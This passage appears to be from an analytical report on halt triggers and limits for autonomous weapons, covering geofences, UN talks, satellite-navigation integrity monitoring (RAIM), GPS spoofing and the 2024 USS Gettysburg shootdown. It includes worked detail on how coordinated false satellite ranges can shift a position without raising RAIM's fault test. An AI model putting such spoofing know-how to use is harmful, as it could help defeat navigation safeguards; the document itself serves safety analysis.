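| Clutter: objects | At most 50 vehicles in the square | Inferred | Recognition software counts them and misses those under cover |
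| Civilian presence | Nobody within 100 m of the target | Unknown | The camera may show people outdoors in the last seconds, but not people inside a building |
| Electronic: jamming | Radio noise below a set level | Measured | The receiver reads the power |
| Electronic: false navigation signals | None | Inferred | Comparison with the motion sensors, which a slow enough shift defeats |
| Electronic: decoy transmitters | None | Unknown | A good decoy sends the same signal as a radar |

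Engineers could move some entries up a grade, for example by training a second classifier to recognise snow so that the munition could infer it. But once engineers have thought of snow, they can simply test the munition over it. The classifier would not help with a flooded field or burnt stubble, which need a more general check for inputs unlike the training data.

The check for civilian presence is harder to improve. A munition's camera cannot pick out a person from 2 km up, and the specification covers people within 100 m whether or not they are in view. An image showing nobody is therefore only slight evidence that nobody is there. A farmhouse beside the radar would be better evidence that people are present, so designers might add a limit on buildings near the target, which software can infer from the image or look up on a stored map.

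A person at the launch site may know about conditions the munition cannot measure. For example, a weather report will mention snow, and recent aerial pictures may show a market near the radar. Each condition in the table should therefore be assigned to either the munition or a person. The munition checks the time, temperature and radio noise throughout its flight, while an officer checks for snow and civilians before launch.

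The officer's information then starts to go out of date. If the square is 75 km away and the munition flies at 150 km/h, the munition arrives half an hour after the last check and may not strike until an hour after that check. In that time, a market can open or a convoy of refugees can stop beside the road. The time limit restricts how old the officer's checks can be when the munition strikes, but it does not detect such changes.

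### Clocks and geofences

An ordinary quartz clock might gain or lose 20 seconds in every million, or about 0.04 seconds in half an hour. Checking a geofence, a boundary stored as coordinates, takes little more work than checking a time limit. If the boundary is a square with sides running north-south and east-west, the munition compares its position with four numbers. Engineers can test both checks on a workbench by feeding in times and positions just inside and just outside each limit.

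They also need to do this only once, because the comparison doesn't depend on the camera image and so gives the same answer over snow as over grass. This isn't possible for a classifier, because no short list of images represents all the others.

The workbench test cannot show whether the munition's position estimate is right. Suppose the estimate puts the munition 800 m west of where it is. It flies east until the estimate reaches the boundary, and by then it is 800 m outside. Over a whole search it could cover a strip of 4 square kilometres that nobody approved, equal to 16% of the square, and still pass every geofence check. This is exactly the kind of failure to stay within an area that Directive 3000.09 covers, but no reading would show it.

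A designer can allow for this by drawing the boundary further in. With a margin of 200 m on every side, the square shrinks from 25 to about 21 square kilometres, and errors of up to 200 m no longer take the munition outside. The margin helps only if someone knows how large the error might be at a given moment, a problem that civil aviation has worked on for decades. The clock can go wrong in the same way if the munition sets it from satellite signals, because anyone who forges those signals can falsify the time as well as the position.

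### Whether limits fixed in advance are enough

Some hold that limits like these already give people enough control. On this view, someone who sets the time, area, kinds of target and number of attacks has made the important decisions, and the weapon only carries them out, so nobody needs a radio link or has to react within seconds. Turkey took a similar position at the UN talks in September 2026. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, it said that references to control and human judgement should not mean constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand.

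Limits can reduce mistakes without improving the software. Suppose the square contains four military radars and 200 other objects of a similar size. The munition recognises all four radars, wrongly labels 1% of the other objects as radars, and attacks the first target it finds. It would have two false targets on average alongside the four real ones, so about a third of attacks would be on the wrong object. If the commander picks a square with four radars but only 20 other objects, the expected number of false targets falls to 0.2, and about one attack in 20 would be on the wrong object.

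Now suppose that snow has fallen, and the munition mislabels 40% of the other objects as radars instead of 1%. Even in the emptier square there are now eight false radars and four real ones, so two attacks in three hit the wrong thing. The time, the area and the number of attacks are all still within their limits. The limit of one strike is valuable because it allows at most one wrong strike, whatever the conditions. But whoever set the limits was relying on an error rate of 1%, and checking that the munition is within them would not show that the rate had changed.

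The limit on target class does not help either, because the same recognition software assigns the label "radar" or "armoured vehicle". All eight false radars in the example pass the check, as would a tractor that the software mistook for an armoured vehicle.

A designer could instead write the limit in measurable terms, and permit attacks only on sources that transmit in a certain frequency band with a certain interval between pulses. The receiver can measure both, so this limit is much easier to test than one based on a label. But because the limit now describes a signal, a civilian radar or a decoy transmitter with similar pulses would also meet it. The designer has made the limit checkable by dropping the requirement that the source be military, which was the reason for the limit.

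US policy already treats naming a class of targets as weaker control than selecting specific targets. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but does not count a model of tank as one. A weapon that may attack any tank of one model is therefore autonomous, however short its flight or small its area, and needs the senior reviews unless an exemption applies. That seems right, because the weapon's software decides which objects belong to the class.

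### Limits in the UN talks

Diplomats have discussed the same limits for several years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises the 2023 report of the group of governmental experts, which concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations.

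The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems), a later draft, is more detailed. Under it, states should limit the target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously. They should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. This would stop the munition from extending its 30-minute limit because a radar had appeared. The draft also prohibits the use of a weapon whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires.

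US Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to stop or seek operator input when it cannot keep to its limits. This draft has no such requirement. It calls for weapons that people can deactivate in time, or that can destroy or neutralise themselves, but it does not specify what should trigger this.

Earlier drafts had confined autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships, but by July 2026 the draft no longer did. The ICRC objected in August, asking for the restriction to be restored and for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Unlike a bus that carries soldiers for a while, a warship is very unlikely to be in civilian use by the time of the strike. The restriction would therefore make outdated information less dangerous, and would make it easier to meet the legal duty to cancel an attack when a target turns out to be protected. It would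 not resolve the objection about classifiers, since the software would still have to recognise the warship.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Human Rights Watch also judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. The December draft therefore shows what states discussed more reliably than what they finally accepted.

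The adopted report defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that this wording may cover networks in which one sensor finds the target, another confirms it and a third machine strikes, with roles that change with circumstances. In such a network, nobody could say in advance exactly which components make up the weapon. Sari's concern is legal, but the point also affects any limit based on testing, because testers approve a particular set of sensors. A munition that takes its target from a drone that was not in the tests is outside its validated envelope, even when all its own readings are normal.

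The convention's review conference, which was to decide the next step, ended on 21 November 2026. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations but failed to get agreement. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for resisting stronger language. Russia had told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. For at least two more years, the time, area and target limits on an autonomous weapon will depend mainly on the policy of the country that uses it, within the general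 law of war.

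## Integrity monitoring in satellite navigation

A munition that keeps 200 m inside its boundary stays in its approved area only while its position error is below 200 m. It cannot measure that error without knowing its true position. Civil aircraft that navigate by satellite have the same problem. Since the late 1980s, aviation engineers have handled it with receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a calculation in the receiver that checks satellite signals against one another. Navipedia's *RAIM* (2011) defines integrity as the ability to warn users in time when they should not use the service. According to Berz's *Advanced RAIM* (2026), most air transport operations now depend on basic RAIM.

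RAIM has all the parts of a halt trigger, and its designers decide in advance how often it may be wrong.

### From ranges to a threshold

Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time at which it sent the signal. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get a range. Its own clock is slightly wrong, and an error of one microsecond adds 300 m to every range. The receiver must therefore solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error. Each satellite in view supplies one equation.

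1. The receiver measures its ranges to *n* satellites.
2. It finds the position and clock error that fit all the ranges best. "Best" means the smallest total of squared mismatches, with more weight on the satellites whose ranges are usually more precise.
3. It works out what each range should have been from the fitted position, and subtracts this from the measured range. The difference is that satellite's residual.
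4. It divides each residual by the normal size of that satellite's errors (the standard deviation, σ), squares the results and adds them up: S = (r₁/σ₁)² + … + (rₙ/σₙ)².
5. If S is above a threshold, it alerts the pilot.

Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) write the same steps in matrix form in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*. After scaling, the measurements are z = Hx + v + f, where x holds the unknowns, H describes the directions to the satellites, v is ordinary noise and f is any fault. The best fit is x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz, the residuals are r = z − Hx̂, and S is the squared length of r.

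If nothing is faulty and the ordinary errors are normally distributed, S follows a chi-square distribution with *n* − 4 degrees of freedom, because fitting the four unknowns removes four degrees of freedom from the *n* measurements. A fault usually makes S larger.

The threshold T depends on the false-alert rate that designers will tolerate and the number of satellites, as *Weighted Least Squared Approach to Fault Detection and Isolation* describes. With six satellites there are two degrees of freedom, and the chance that S exceeds T without a fault is e^(−T/2). A false-alert rate of 0.00001 therefore gives T = 23. The same rate gives 19.5 with five satellites and 28.5 with eight.

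Suppose S is 9. Ordinary errors produce a sum at least that large about once in 90 tests, so the receiver carries on. They produce a sum of 30 or more only about once in three million tests, so a fault is a much better explanation for a sum that large, and the receiver raises an alert.

A munition that ran this test every second for 30 minutes would run it 1,800 times. With a false-alarm probability of 0.00001 per test, it would halt unnecessarily on about one flight in 55 if each second's errors were independent. In practice, errors last longer than a second, so false halts would be somewhat rarer.

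### One wrong range among six

This example shows how a single fault spreads through the fit. Five satellites are spaced evenly around the sky, each 30 degrees above the horizon, with one due west. A sixth is directly overhead. The normal error of each range is 5 m, and the range to the western satellite is 43.3 m too long. For simplicity, the other five ranges are exact.

| Satellite | Error in range | Residual after the fit | Contribution to S |
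|---|---|---|---|
| West | 43.3 m | 17.3 m | 12.0 |
| The two nearest to it | 0 | −14.0 m each | 15.7 together |
| The two furthest from it | 0 | 5.4 m each | 2.3 together |
| Overhead | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 30, so the receiver alerts. The fit has shifted the position 20 m east and 17 m upwards to match the bad range, and has spread much of the remaining error over satellites that were working correctly. If the western range had been only 24 m too long, S would have been about 9, and the receiver would not have alerted even though the position was 11 m too far east.

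With only four satellites, the fit is exact and all the residuals are zero however wrong the ranges are, so the receiver cannot detect a fault. A fifth satellite lets the receiver detect a fault but not locate it, because leaving out any one of the five gives four ranges that fit perfectly. With six, the receiver can leave out each satellite in turn and test the remaining five. Normally only the set without the faulty satellite will agree, and the receiver can continue with that set. Garmin's *What Is RAIM and How Does It Affect Approach Operations?* (2026), from a manual for pilots, gives the same minimums of five and six.

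*Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) calls the leave-one-out comparison "solution separation" and distinguishes it from the residual test above. In *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*, Joerger and Pervan point out that excluding a satellite makes an interruption less likely but raises the risk of an undetected error, since the receiver may drop a healthy satellite and keep the bad one. A weapon's designer would face the same tradeoff in deciding whether the weapon should ignore a suspect sensor or halt.

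Having enough satellites does not guarantee that the receiver can detect a fault in any one of them. The overhead satellite's residual is zero in the table and would stay zero if its measured range were 100 m too long. The computed height would then be 200 m too low, but S would not change. The five satellites at the same elevation cannot distinguish a change in height from a change in the receiver's clock, so the receiver relies on the overhead satellite alone to separate them.

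### Protection levels and alert limits

A passed fault test therefore does not show how large the position error might be. To assess this, the receiver computes a protection level, which *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) describes as the largest error that the test is not expected to detect.

The calculation starts with the share of faults that the test is allowed to miss. Navipedia puts the probability of a GPS failure at about one in 10,000 per hour, while many flight operations can accept only one dangerous undetected error in ten million hours, so the test may miss about one fault in 1,000. For each satellite, the receiver calculates the smallest range error that the test would catch 999 times in 1,000, and how far that error would move the position. It then takes the largest of these position shifts and adds an allowance for ordinary noise.

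In the six-satellite example, the test detects a range error on one of the five lower satellites only when the error reaches roughly 62 m, which moves the position about 28 m horizontally. Ordinary noise adds about 20 m, so the horizontal protection level is just under 50 m. The vertical protection level is infinite because the test cannot detect an error of any size in the overhead range.

Whether 50 m is acceptable depends on the alert limit, the largest position error that the operation can tolerate. Navipedia explains that the actual error cannot be known during a flight, so a system becomes unavailable when its protection level exceeds the alert limit. The other two requirements in the specification are the time to alert, which is the longest permitted delay before the warning arrives, and the integrity risk, which is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a warning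 within that time.

The warning times and most of the risk figures below are the international standards as reproduced in the Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines' *Memorandum Circular No. 05-2020* (2020). Most of the alert limits come from Navipedia.

| Phase of flight | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time to alert | Integrity risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over oceans and remote areas | 7.4 km | None | 5 minutes | 1 in 10 million per hour |
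| Other en-route flight | 3.7 km | None | 15 seconds | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Near an airport | 1.85 km | None | 15 seconds | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | None | 10 seconds | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Approach with basic vertical guidance | 40 m | 50 m | 10 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Satellite-guided approach to 200 feet | 40 m | 35 m | 6 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach |

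The example receiver could support everything down to an approach without vertical guidance, but not the operations in the last two rows, which need more than basic RAIM. Navipedia lists them among the services of EGNOS, a European system that monitors satellites from the ground and broadcasts warnings.

The alert limit determines which departures from normal are relevant, a question that the example of the one-degree-colder munition left open. Missing a satellite fault that shifts an airliner's calculated position by 20 m in mid-ocean does no harm and does not count against the integrity risk. Aviation can set this limit because the size of a position error is a good measure of danger to an aircraft.

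### Alerts when nothing is wrong

The protection level depends on where the satellites are, how precise their signals normally are and which error rates the designers have chosen, but not on the ranges the receiver has just measured. A receiver can therefore raise an alert even when all its ranges agree perfectly, if the satellites are so badly placed that it could miss a dangerous fault.

Pilots treat unavailable RAIM as seriously as a detected fault. Garmin's instructions require a pilot to abandon the approach if RAIM is unavailable at the point where the final approach begins. Because satellite orbits are known in advance, the receiver can also predict whether enough satellites will be in view at the destination, so the pilot can learn of a problem before take-off.

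In the presentation *Maritime integrity*, Hargraves (2023) calls the warning about poor satellite geometry an "amber light". Setting its threshold requires judgement, because accepting bad geometry reduces safety and rejecting good geometry makes the service seldom available. Hargraves also points out that the maritime standard allows roughly one false alarm in 35 days but sets no limit on missed faults. A manufacturer could meet such a standard with a monitor that hardly ever raised an alarm.

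Aviation standards fix the rates of both false alerts and missed faults. The permitted false alert rate determines the detection threshold, and the permitted missed fault rate determines how large an undetected error the receiver must allow for. When there are fewer satellites or they are badly placed, both rates stay the same but the protection level grows. At times and places where it exceeds the alert limit, the system is unavailable to the pilot.

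### Advanced RAIM

The original RAIM uses fixed assumptions about how accurate GPS is and how often its satellites fail. The *ARAIM Milestone 2 Report* explains that Advanced RAIM (ARAIM) lets a ground system update these assumptions and send them to the aircraft, which is useful for newer constellations whose fault rates may start high and fall. ARAIM may also support vertical guidance, where an undetected error is more dangerous than in level flight.

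The ground system collects data from a worldwide network of receivers. According to Berz, it will make monthly revisions to figures including the normal error of each satellite's signal, the probability that the satellite is faulty, and the probability that a whole constellation is faulty at once. The aircraft then tests its position against fault combinations likely enough to matter.

Basic RAIM normally assumes that at most one satellite is faulty, which Navipedia identifies as a weakness. Suppose each satellite has a one in 100,000 chance of being faulty at a given moment, as in a simulation that Berz presents. With eight satellites in view, the chance that at least two are independently faulty is about three in a billion. With 30 satellites from several constellations, it is about 44 in a billion, so adding satellites improves the test but makes the single-fault assumption less likely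 to hold.

Faults with a shared cause, called common-mode failures, are a greater concern. In the same simulation, a whole constellation has a one in 10,000 chance of being faulty, ten times that of a single satellite. One wrong value for the Earth's orientation, sent up from the ground, could corrupt every satellite in a constellation. A receiver that uses only GPS might not detect the fault, but one that also uses Europe's Galileo could detect a mismatch between the two constellations.

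The UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, announced standards for Advanced RAIM in April 2025. Berz expected the horizontal service to begin around 2026 and the vertical one around 2030.

### False signals that agree

Berz's 2012 list of threats to positioning covers failing clocks, distorted signals, solar storms and reflections from the aircraft itself. These threats all come from nature or equipment, and the list does not include spoofing, the deliberate transmission of false satellite signals.

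Jamming is easier to handle than spoofing because it drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver loses the ranges it needs for its test and the pilot gets an alert. A spoofer supplies a full set of plausible signals. To move the six-satellite receiver's position 800 m west of the truth, the spoofer makes the western range 693 m shorter, the two ranges nearest to it 214 m shorter and the two furthest from it 560 m longer, and leaves the overhead range alone. A receiver 800 m further west would measure these same ranges, so the fit moves 800 m while the residuals and the sum computed from them do not change.

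Bruvik and colleagues explain that, in general, the fit absorbs any part of a fault that matches a change of position, so the residuals contain only what is left. Without an assumption about which faults can occur, the protection level is infinite. RAIM's designers make it finite by assuming that only one or a few satellites are faulty, but a spoofer can falsify all of them. The example receiver would still report a protection level of just under 50 m while its position was 800 m wrong.

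Spoofing is now common near war zones. Since 2023, airline crews have often reported it over the eastern Mediterranean and the Black Sea, and some receivers have given Beirut airport as the position of aircraft that were in flight.

RAIM can catch a careless spoofer. If the receiver is still tracking two real satellites alongside four false ones, the two groups disagree and S rises sharply. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* reports that researchers have also combined RAIM with ranges to mobile-phone masts and Wi-Fi stations. These signals could help a phone in a city, but on a battlefield the masts may have no power, or the enemy may run them.

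That leaves a munition with its motion sensors, which need no outside signal but drift. Good aircraft sensors drift by about one nautical mile an hour, or 0.5 m per second, and a small munition's sensors usually drift much faster. Even at the aircraft rate, drift would set off the 150 m position trigger after about five minutes. Resetting the sensors from the satellites would stop these false halts but bring back the common-mode problem. Even without resets, the comparison could miss a spoofer who shifts the position slowly. A shift of 800 m over half an hour is 0.44 m per second, which is slower than the drift.

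A stricter design would use the protection level. After the last position fix that its designers trust, the munition would assume that its error grows at the worst credible drift rate, and halt when that error reached its alert limit. At 0.5 m per second, a 200 m margin would last between six and seven minutes. This is safe against spoofing because it does not use the satellites, but it rules out a 30-minute search. In heavily spoofed areas, designers may have to choose between a short flight and a position estimate that the enemy can falsify. A camera that matches the ground below to a stored map could provide new fixes, if the ground still looks like the map.

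### What a weapon could borrow

Aviation's stated risk budget would be the most useful thing to copy. Directive 3000.09 requires "acceptable" levels of failure without giving a number, while aviation's figure can be divided among the possible causes. Suppose a commander accepts one engagement in 10,000 in which the munition is more than 200 m off position and does not halt in time. If jamming and spoofing cause errors of that size on one flight in 100, the monitor may miss no more than one in 100 of them. Testers can check this limit with a few hundred simulated attacks, if the simulations resemble what the enemy does. As the Patriot figures showed, the budget should be per engagement, not per flight.

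Weapons could also halt when they cannot guarantee that they would detect an error. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link or Mode 1 codes, so it could hardly have discovered that its classification was wrong. This was equivalent to bad satellite geometry, and it existed before any aircraft appeared. A munition might similarly halt when haze leaves too few pixels on the target for its camera to contradict its radio receiver, even if both currently indicate a radar. Planners could work out many such cases before launch from the weather, the route and the expected jamming, as with the forecast for pilots.

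Autonomous weapons also need a deadline for warnings, as aircraft do, but aviation's time limits do not carry over. The time to alert covers the whole delay between the dangerous error and the warning, including any persistence requirement. In a ten-second dive that needs its last three seconds to pull out, a monitor that takes the full six seconds allowed for landing could halt the dive in time only if the error began in the first second. A designer can work backwards from the pull-out height to the longest allowable delay, and may find that the trigger has to act before the dive.

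### Errors with no record behind them

RAIM's thresholds depend on the quality of the error figures used to set them, and aviation has excellent figures. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *ARAIM Performance Analysis (PAN) Report #14* (2023) covers GPS from January 2008 and Galileo from January 2020. The same satellites pass over different countries, so a record that engineers collect in one place is useful in another. A munition's recognition errors depend much more on local conditions, so its record would be harder to apply elsewhere.

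Bruvik and colleagues ran into this problem when they adapted RAIM to landing by camera. A neural network marks the corners of the runway in an image, and a geometric fit finds the aircraft's position and orientation. Four corners with two image coordinates each give eight measurements for six unknowns. This leaves two extra measurements, as with six satellites, so the same false-alert rate would give the same threshold of 23. But they found no equivalent of the satellites' fault record for neural networks. They assumed that every corner fails independently with the same probability, and left measuring that probability to future work.

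If wrong corners were ten times as likely as assumed, the risk from undetected faults would also be about ten times as high, but the calculated protection level would stay the same. The assumption that corners fail independently is also doubtful, because glare or snow can hide several at once, and with four corners the method can monitor only one wrong corner at a time. If the network marked a parallel runway of the same size, the four corners would probably fit together perfectly and give a position several hundred metres to one side, much as a spoofer's ranges do.

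Camera-based landing is still easier to monitor than target recognition, because a runway has known dimensions and every corner constrains the same position. A classifier that labels an object "radar vehicle" produces no comparable residuals to check for inconsistency. The munition's closest equivalent to redundant measurements is a second sensor, such as its radio receiver. Two sensors identifying one target, like five satellites in a position fix, can reveal a conflict but not which of them is wrong.

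## Disagreement between sensors and the USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024

In December 2024, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for a missile, although the ship had several ways of identifying aircraft. People decided to fire, so this was not an autonomous engagement, but an automatic trigger for halting it would have had to work with the same evidence.

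### The night of 21 December

The *Gettysburg* directed air and missile defence for a group of ships around the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The group entered the Red Sea on 14 December to fight the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel movement that had been firing at shipping. Shukla's *Anatomy of a Fratricide* reconstructs the night of the shootdown from the Navy's redacted report. The carrier launched its first strike on the Houthis at 18:17 GMT on 21 December, and they responded with drones and cruise missiles. At 21:09 two cruisers each fired an SM-2 surface-to-air missile at an incoming missile. By 21:51 all the strike aircraft were back on the carrier, and only a few patrol, tanker and radar planes were still in the air.

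At 23:23 the *Gettysburg* detected two approaching tracks. About a minute later it fired an SM-2 at one of them in self-defence, and about 40 seconds after that it fired a second missile at the other. Both tracks were two-seat F/A-18F Super Hornets coming in to land. The leading jet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its crew thought the missile was meant for a drone until it turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The jet behind accelerated, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

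### What each source showed

| Source | What it showed about the jets | Its condition |
|---|---|---|
| The ship's main radar | Two approaching tracks | The crew had reduced its coverage for a helicopter landing until shortly before the launches |
| IFF | No friendly label on the crew's screens | It had failed five times in five hours |
| Link 16, a radio network on which aircraft report their position and identity | No friendly label on the cruiser | It dropped out often, once for about three hours that evening |
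| Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which merges radar data from several ships and aircraft | Nothing that corrected the crew | It had known faults, and IFF replies did not always match its tracks |
| An E-2D Hawkeye radar plane | Nothing that corrected the crew | Its radar was giving trouble |
| People on the carrier | Contact with the leading jet, then friendly symbols on a screen at 23:25 | Their warnings did not get through |

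The IFF had the worst record. Shukla found an average of eleven failures a day in the logbook for the week before the shootdown, all in Mode 5, the encrypted form of IFF that US aircraft now use. A working system should have had none. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists symptoms including out-of-date replies on the display and replies not attached to the right track. The crew did not report the last five failures to the strike group, whose standing orders called for fully working IFF. A new watch then took over in the control room and, according to The Washington Times (2025), did not know that the IFF was faulty.

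Five failures in five hours was not unusual for the ship. At eleven a day, chance alone would produce five or more in a five-hour stretch about one time in 12. A monitor that used the previous week as its baseline would probably not have raised an alarm, but one that used the design figure of zero would have raised one at the first failure.

The Gettysburg already had a kind of halt trigger. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of this type, described it in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the Navy published its report. He writes that the ship automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any launch, and that its missile system blocks the launch if a valid reply comes back. This check could not distinguish a broken IFF from a target that did not answer, so the fault let the launch go ahead. Eyer adds that the strike group was under attack,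 and that in such conditions ships are supposed to destroy anything they have not positively identified as friendly. A missing reply therefore counted against the jets, as it had against the Tornado in 2003.

Querying an aircraft known to be friendly would test the IFF itself. The *Gettysburg* had its own helicopter flying nearby. If the system could not display the helicopter's reply, a missing reply from a jet would not have been evidence that the jet was hostile, and a trigger could have warned the crew of this. The trigger should probably not have blocked every launch, since the ship had fired at real missiles two hours earlier. It could have required the captain to ask the carrier before firing at anything on the basis of a missing reply.

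### How much the investigators blamed the sensors

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not mention any sensor fault. It attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that crew members did not persist in raising their doubts. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and its crew did not understand the plan for the aircraft's return.

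The full report gives equipment a larger role. TWZ quotes a passage listing the poor condition of the IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances of the captain's decision. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) says no mechanical failure contributed, but also lists the IFF malfunction among the reasons the jets appeared as "unknown". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that connects the ship's radar, computers and missiles. A senior officer told reporters the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers.

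Investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also found that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the report as saying that people across the group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown. At 23:25 a military lawyer on the group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what the cruiser had called a missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

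These findings are compatible, because faulty equipment left the jets unidentified and people then treated unidentified objects as missiles. An automatic comparison of labels might have helped with the second step, since the same object was marked friendly on one screen and hostile on another. But it could have worked only if the ships' data links were passing those labels between them, and on this evidence the links were not reliable enough to count on.

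Like the *Gettysburg*, a German warship mistakenly fired at a US aircraft in the Red Sea, in this case a drone, in February 2024. Business Insider reports that the missiles failed to reach the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* was prompted by the loss of three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026, but later reports attributed the losses to a crewed fighter, so the incident is of little use for understanding automated triggers.

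### A gap between two positions

Before software can compare two identities, it has to decide whether two sources are describing the same object. It does this by comparing positions. Suppose that a ship's radar and a jet's own position report each have a normal error of 100 m in every direction. Both errors contribute to the gap between them, so the normal gap is √(100² + 100²) = 141 m, not 100 m. The software divides the gap by this figure, east-west and north-south separately, squares the results and adds them:

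D² = (east gap² + north gap²) / (100² + 100²)

If both sources are tracking the same jet, D² exceeds 9.2 in about 1 in 100 comparisons. A gap of 300 m east and 100 m north gives D² = 5, which is below that threshold, so the software treats the two positions as belonging to one object and attaches the jet's identity to the radar track. The reasoning is the same as in the satellite residual test, but with two sources instead of six ranges.

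If the position report is ten seconds old, a jet flying at 300 knots (154 m per second) is 1,540 m past its reported position, and D² is about 119. The software then treats the report and the radar return as two objects, a friendly jet at the reported position and an unidentified object at the radar position. It can project the old report forward using the jet's last known velocity, which works until the jet turns.

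A large gap between two position estimates stops the loitering munition's attack, but on a ship it can cause a friendly aircraft to lose its label, making an attack more likely. A designer can prevent this by adding a category for possible friends. If a friendly report has recently gone stale near an unlabelled track, the software should put the track in that category and require a person to rule out that it is friendly.

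### A clash over identity

Labels such as "missile" and "aircraft" have no distance between them, so software needs another way to measure disagreement. One common method is Dempster's rule, which the statistician Arthur Dempster published in 1967. Each source divides a total of 1 among the possible answers and "unknown". The share for "unknown" is evidence the source does not commit to any answer, and it does not count against any of them.

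A hypothetical air-defence weapon has a radar and an infrared camera. The radar assigns 0.9 to "missile" and 0.1 to "unknown", and the camera assigns 0.8 to "aircraft" and 0.2 to "unknown". The rule multiplies each radar share by each camera share.

| | Infrared: aircraft, 0.8 | Infrared: unknown, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Radar: missile, 0.9 | Contradiction, 0.72 | Missile, 0.18 |
| Radar: unknown, 0.1 | Aircraft, 0.08 | Unknown, 0.02 |

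An object cannot be both a missile and an aircraft, so the 0.72 cannot be assigned to any answer. It is called the conflict, usually written K. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the remaining 0.28 to total 1, which gives "missile" 0.18 / 0.28, or 64%, "aircraft" 29%, and "unknown" 7%.

Two sensors with weak evidence can produce the same 64%. If each gives 0.4 to "missile" and 0.6 to "unknown", the conflict is zero and "missile" gets 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. An operator who sees only "missile, 64%" cannot tell weak agreement from direct contradiction. Contradiction is a much better reason to halt, because one of the sensors is very probably wrong or detecting a different object.

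A strict threshold on the fused result will not always make up for this. Suppose the weapon fires only above 90%, so a fused result of 64% would block it. If another radar then reports the same object and also gives 0.9 to "missile", the fused result rises to 95% and the weapon fires, although the infrared camera still shows an aircraft. The conflict across all three sources rises to 0.79. But if the software combines the sources one at a time, the conflict in the last step is only 0.26, because the earlier step discarded most of it. A trigger needs to keep a running total of the conflict as well as the fused result.

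The mathematician Lotfi Zadeh found a more extreme case. In a version adapted to this weapon, the radar gives 0.99 to "missile" and 0.01 to "drone", and the infrared sensor gives 0.99 to "aircraft" and 0.01 to "drone". Only "drone" gets a nonzero value from both sensors, so the rule gives it 100%, with a conflict of 0.9999.

Ronald Yager, an American computer scientist, proposed adding the conflict to "unknown" instead of discarding it. In the radar and infrared example, this gives "missile" 18%, "aircraft" 8% and "unknown" 74%. A weapon that fires only at confirmed missiles would hold fire, but it would shoot if its rule were to destroy anything not confirmed as friendly.

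### Sources that contribute nothing

A conflict trigger would probably not have saved the Super Hornet. The rule registers a conflict only if sources support different answers, and a broken IFF does not support "aircraft". Suppose the radar assigns 0.9 to "missile" and the faulty IFF assigns everything to "unknown". The conflict is zero and the fused result stays at 90% "missile". If the software instead treats a missing reply as evidence of a missile and assigns 0.5 to "missile", the fused result rises to 95%, still with no conflict. A working IFF that received a valid reply might assign 0.99 to "aircraft". The conflict would then be 0.89, and the fused result would be 91% "aircraft".

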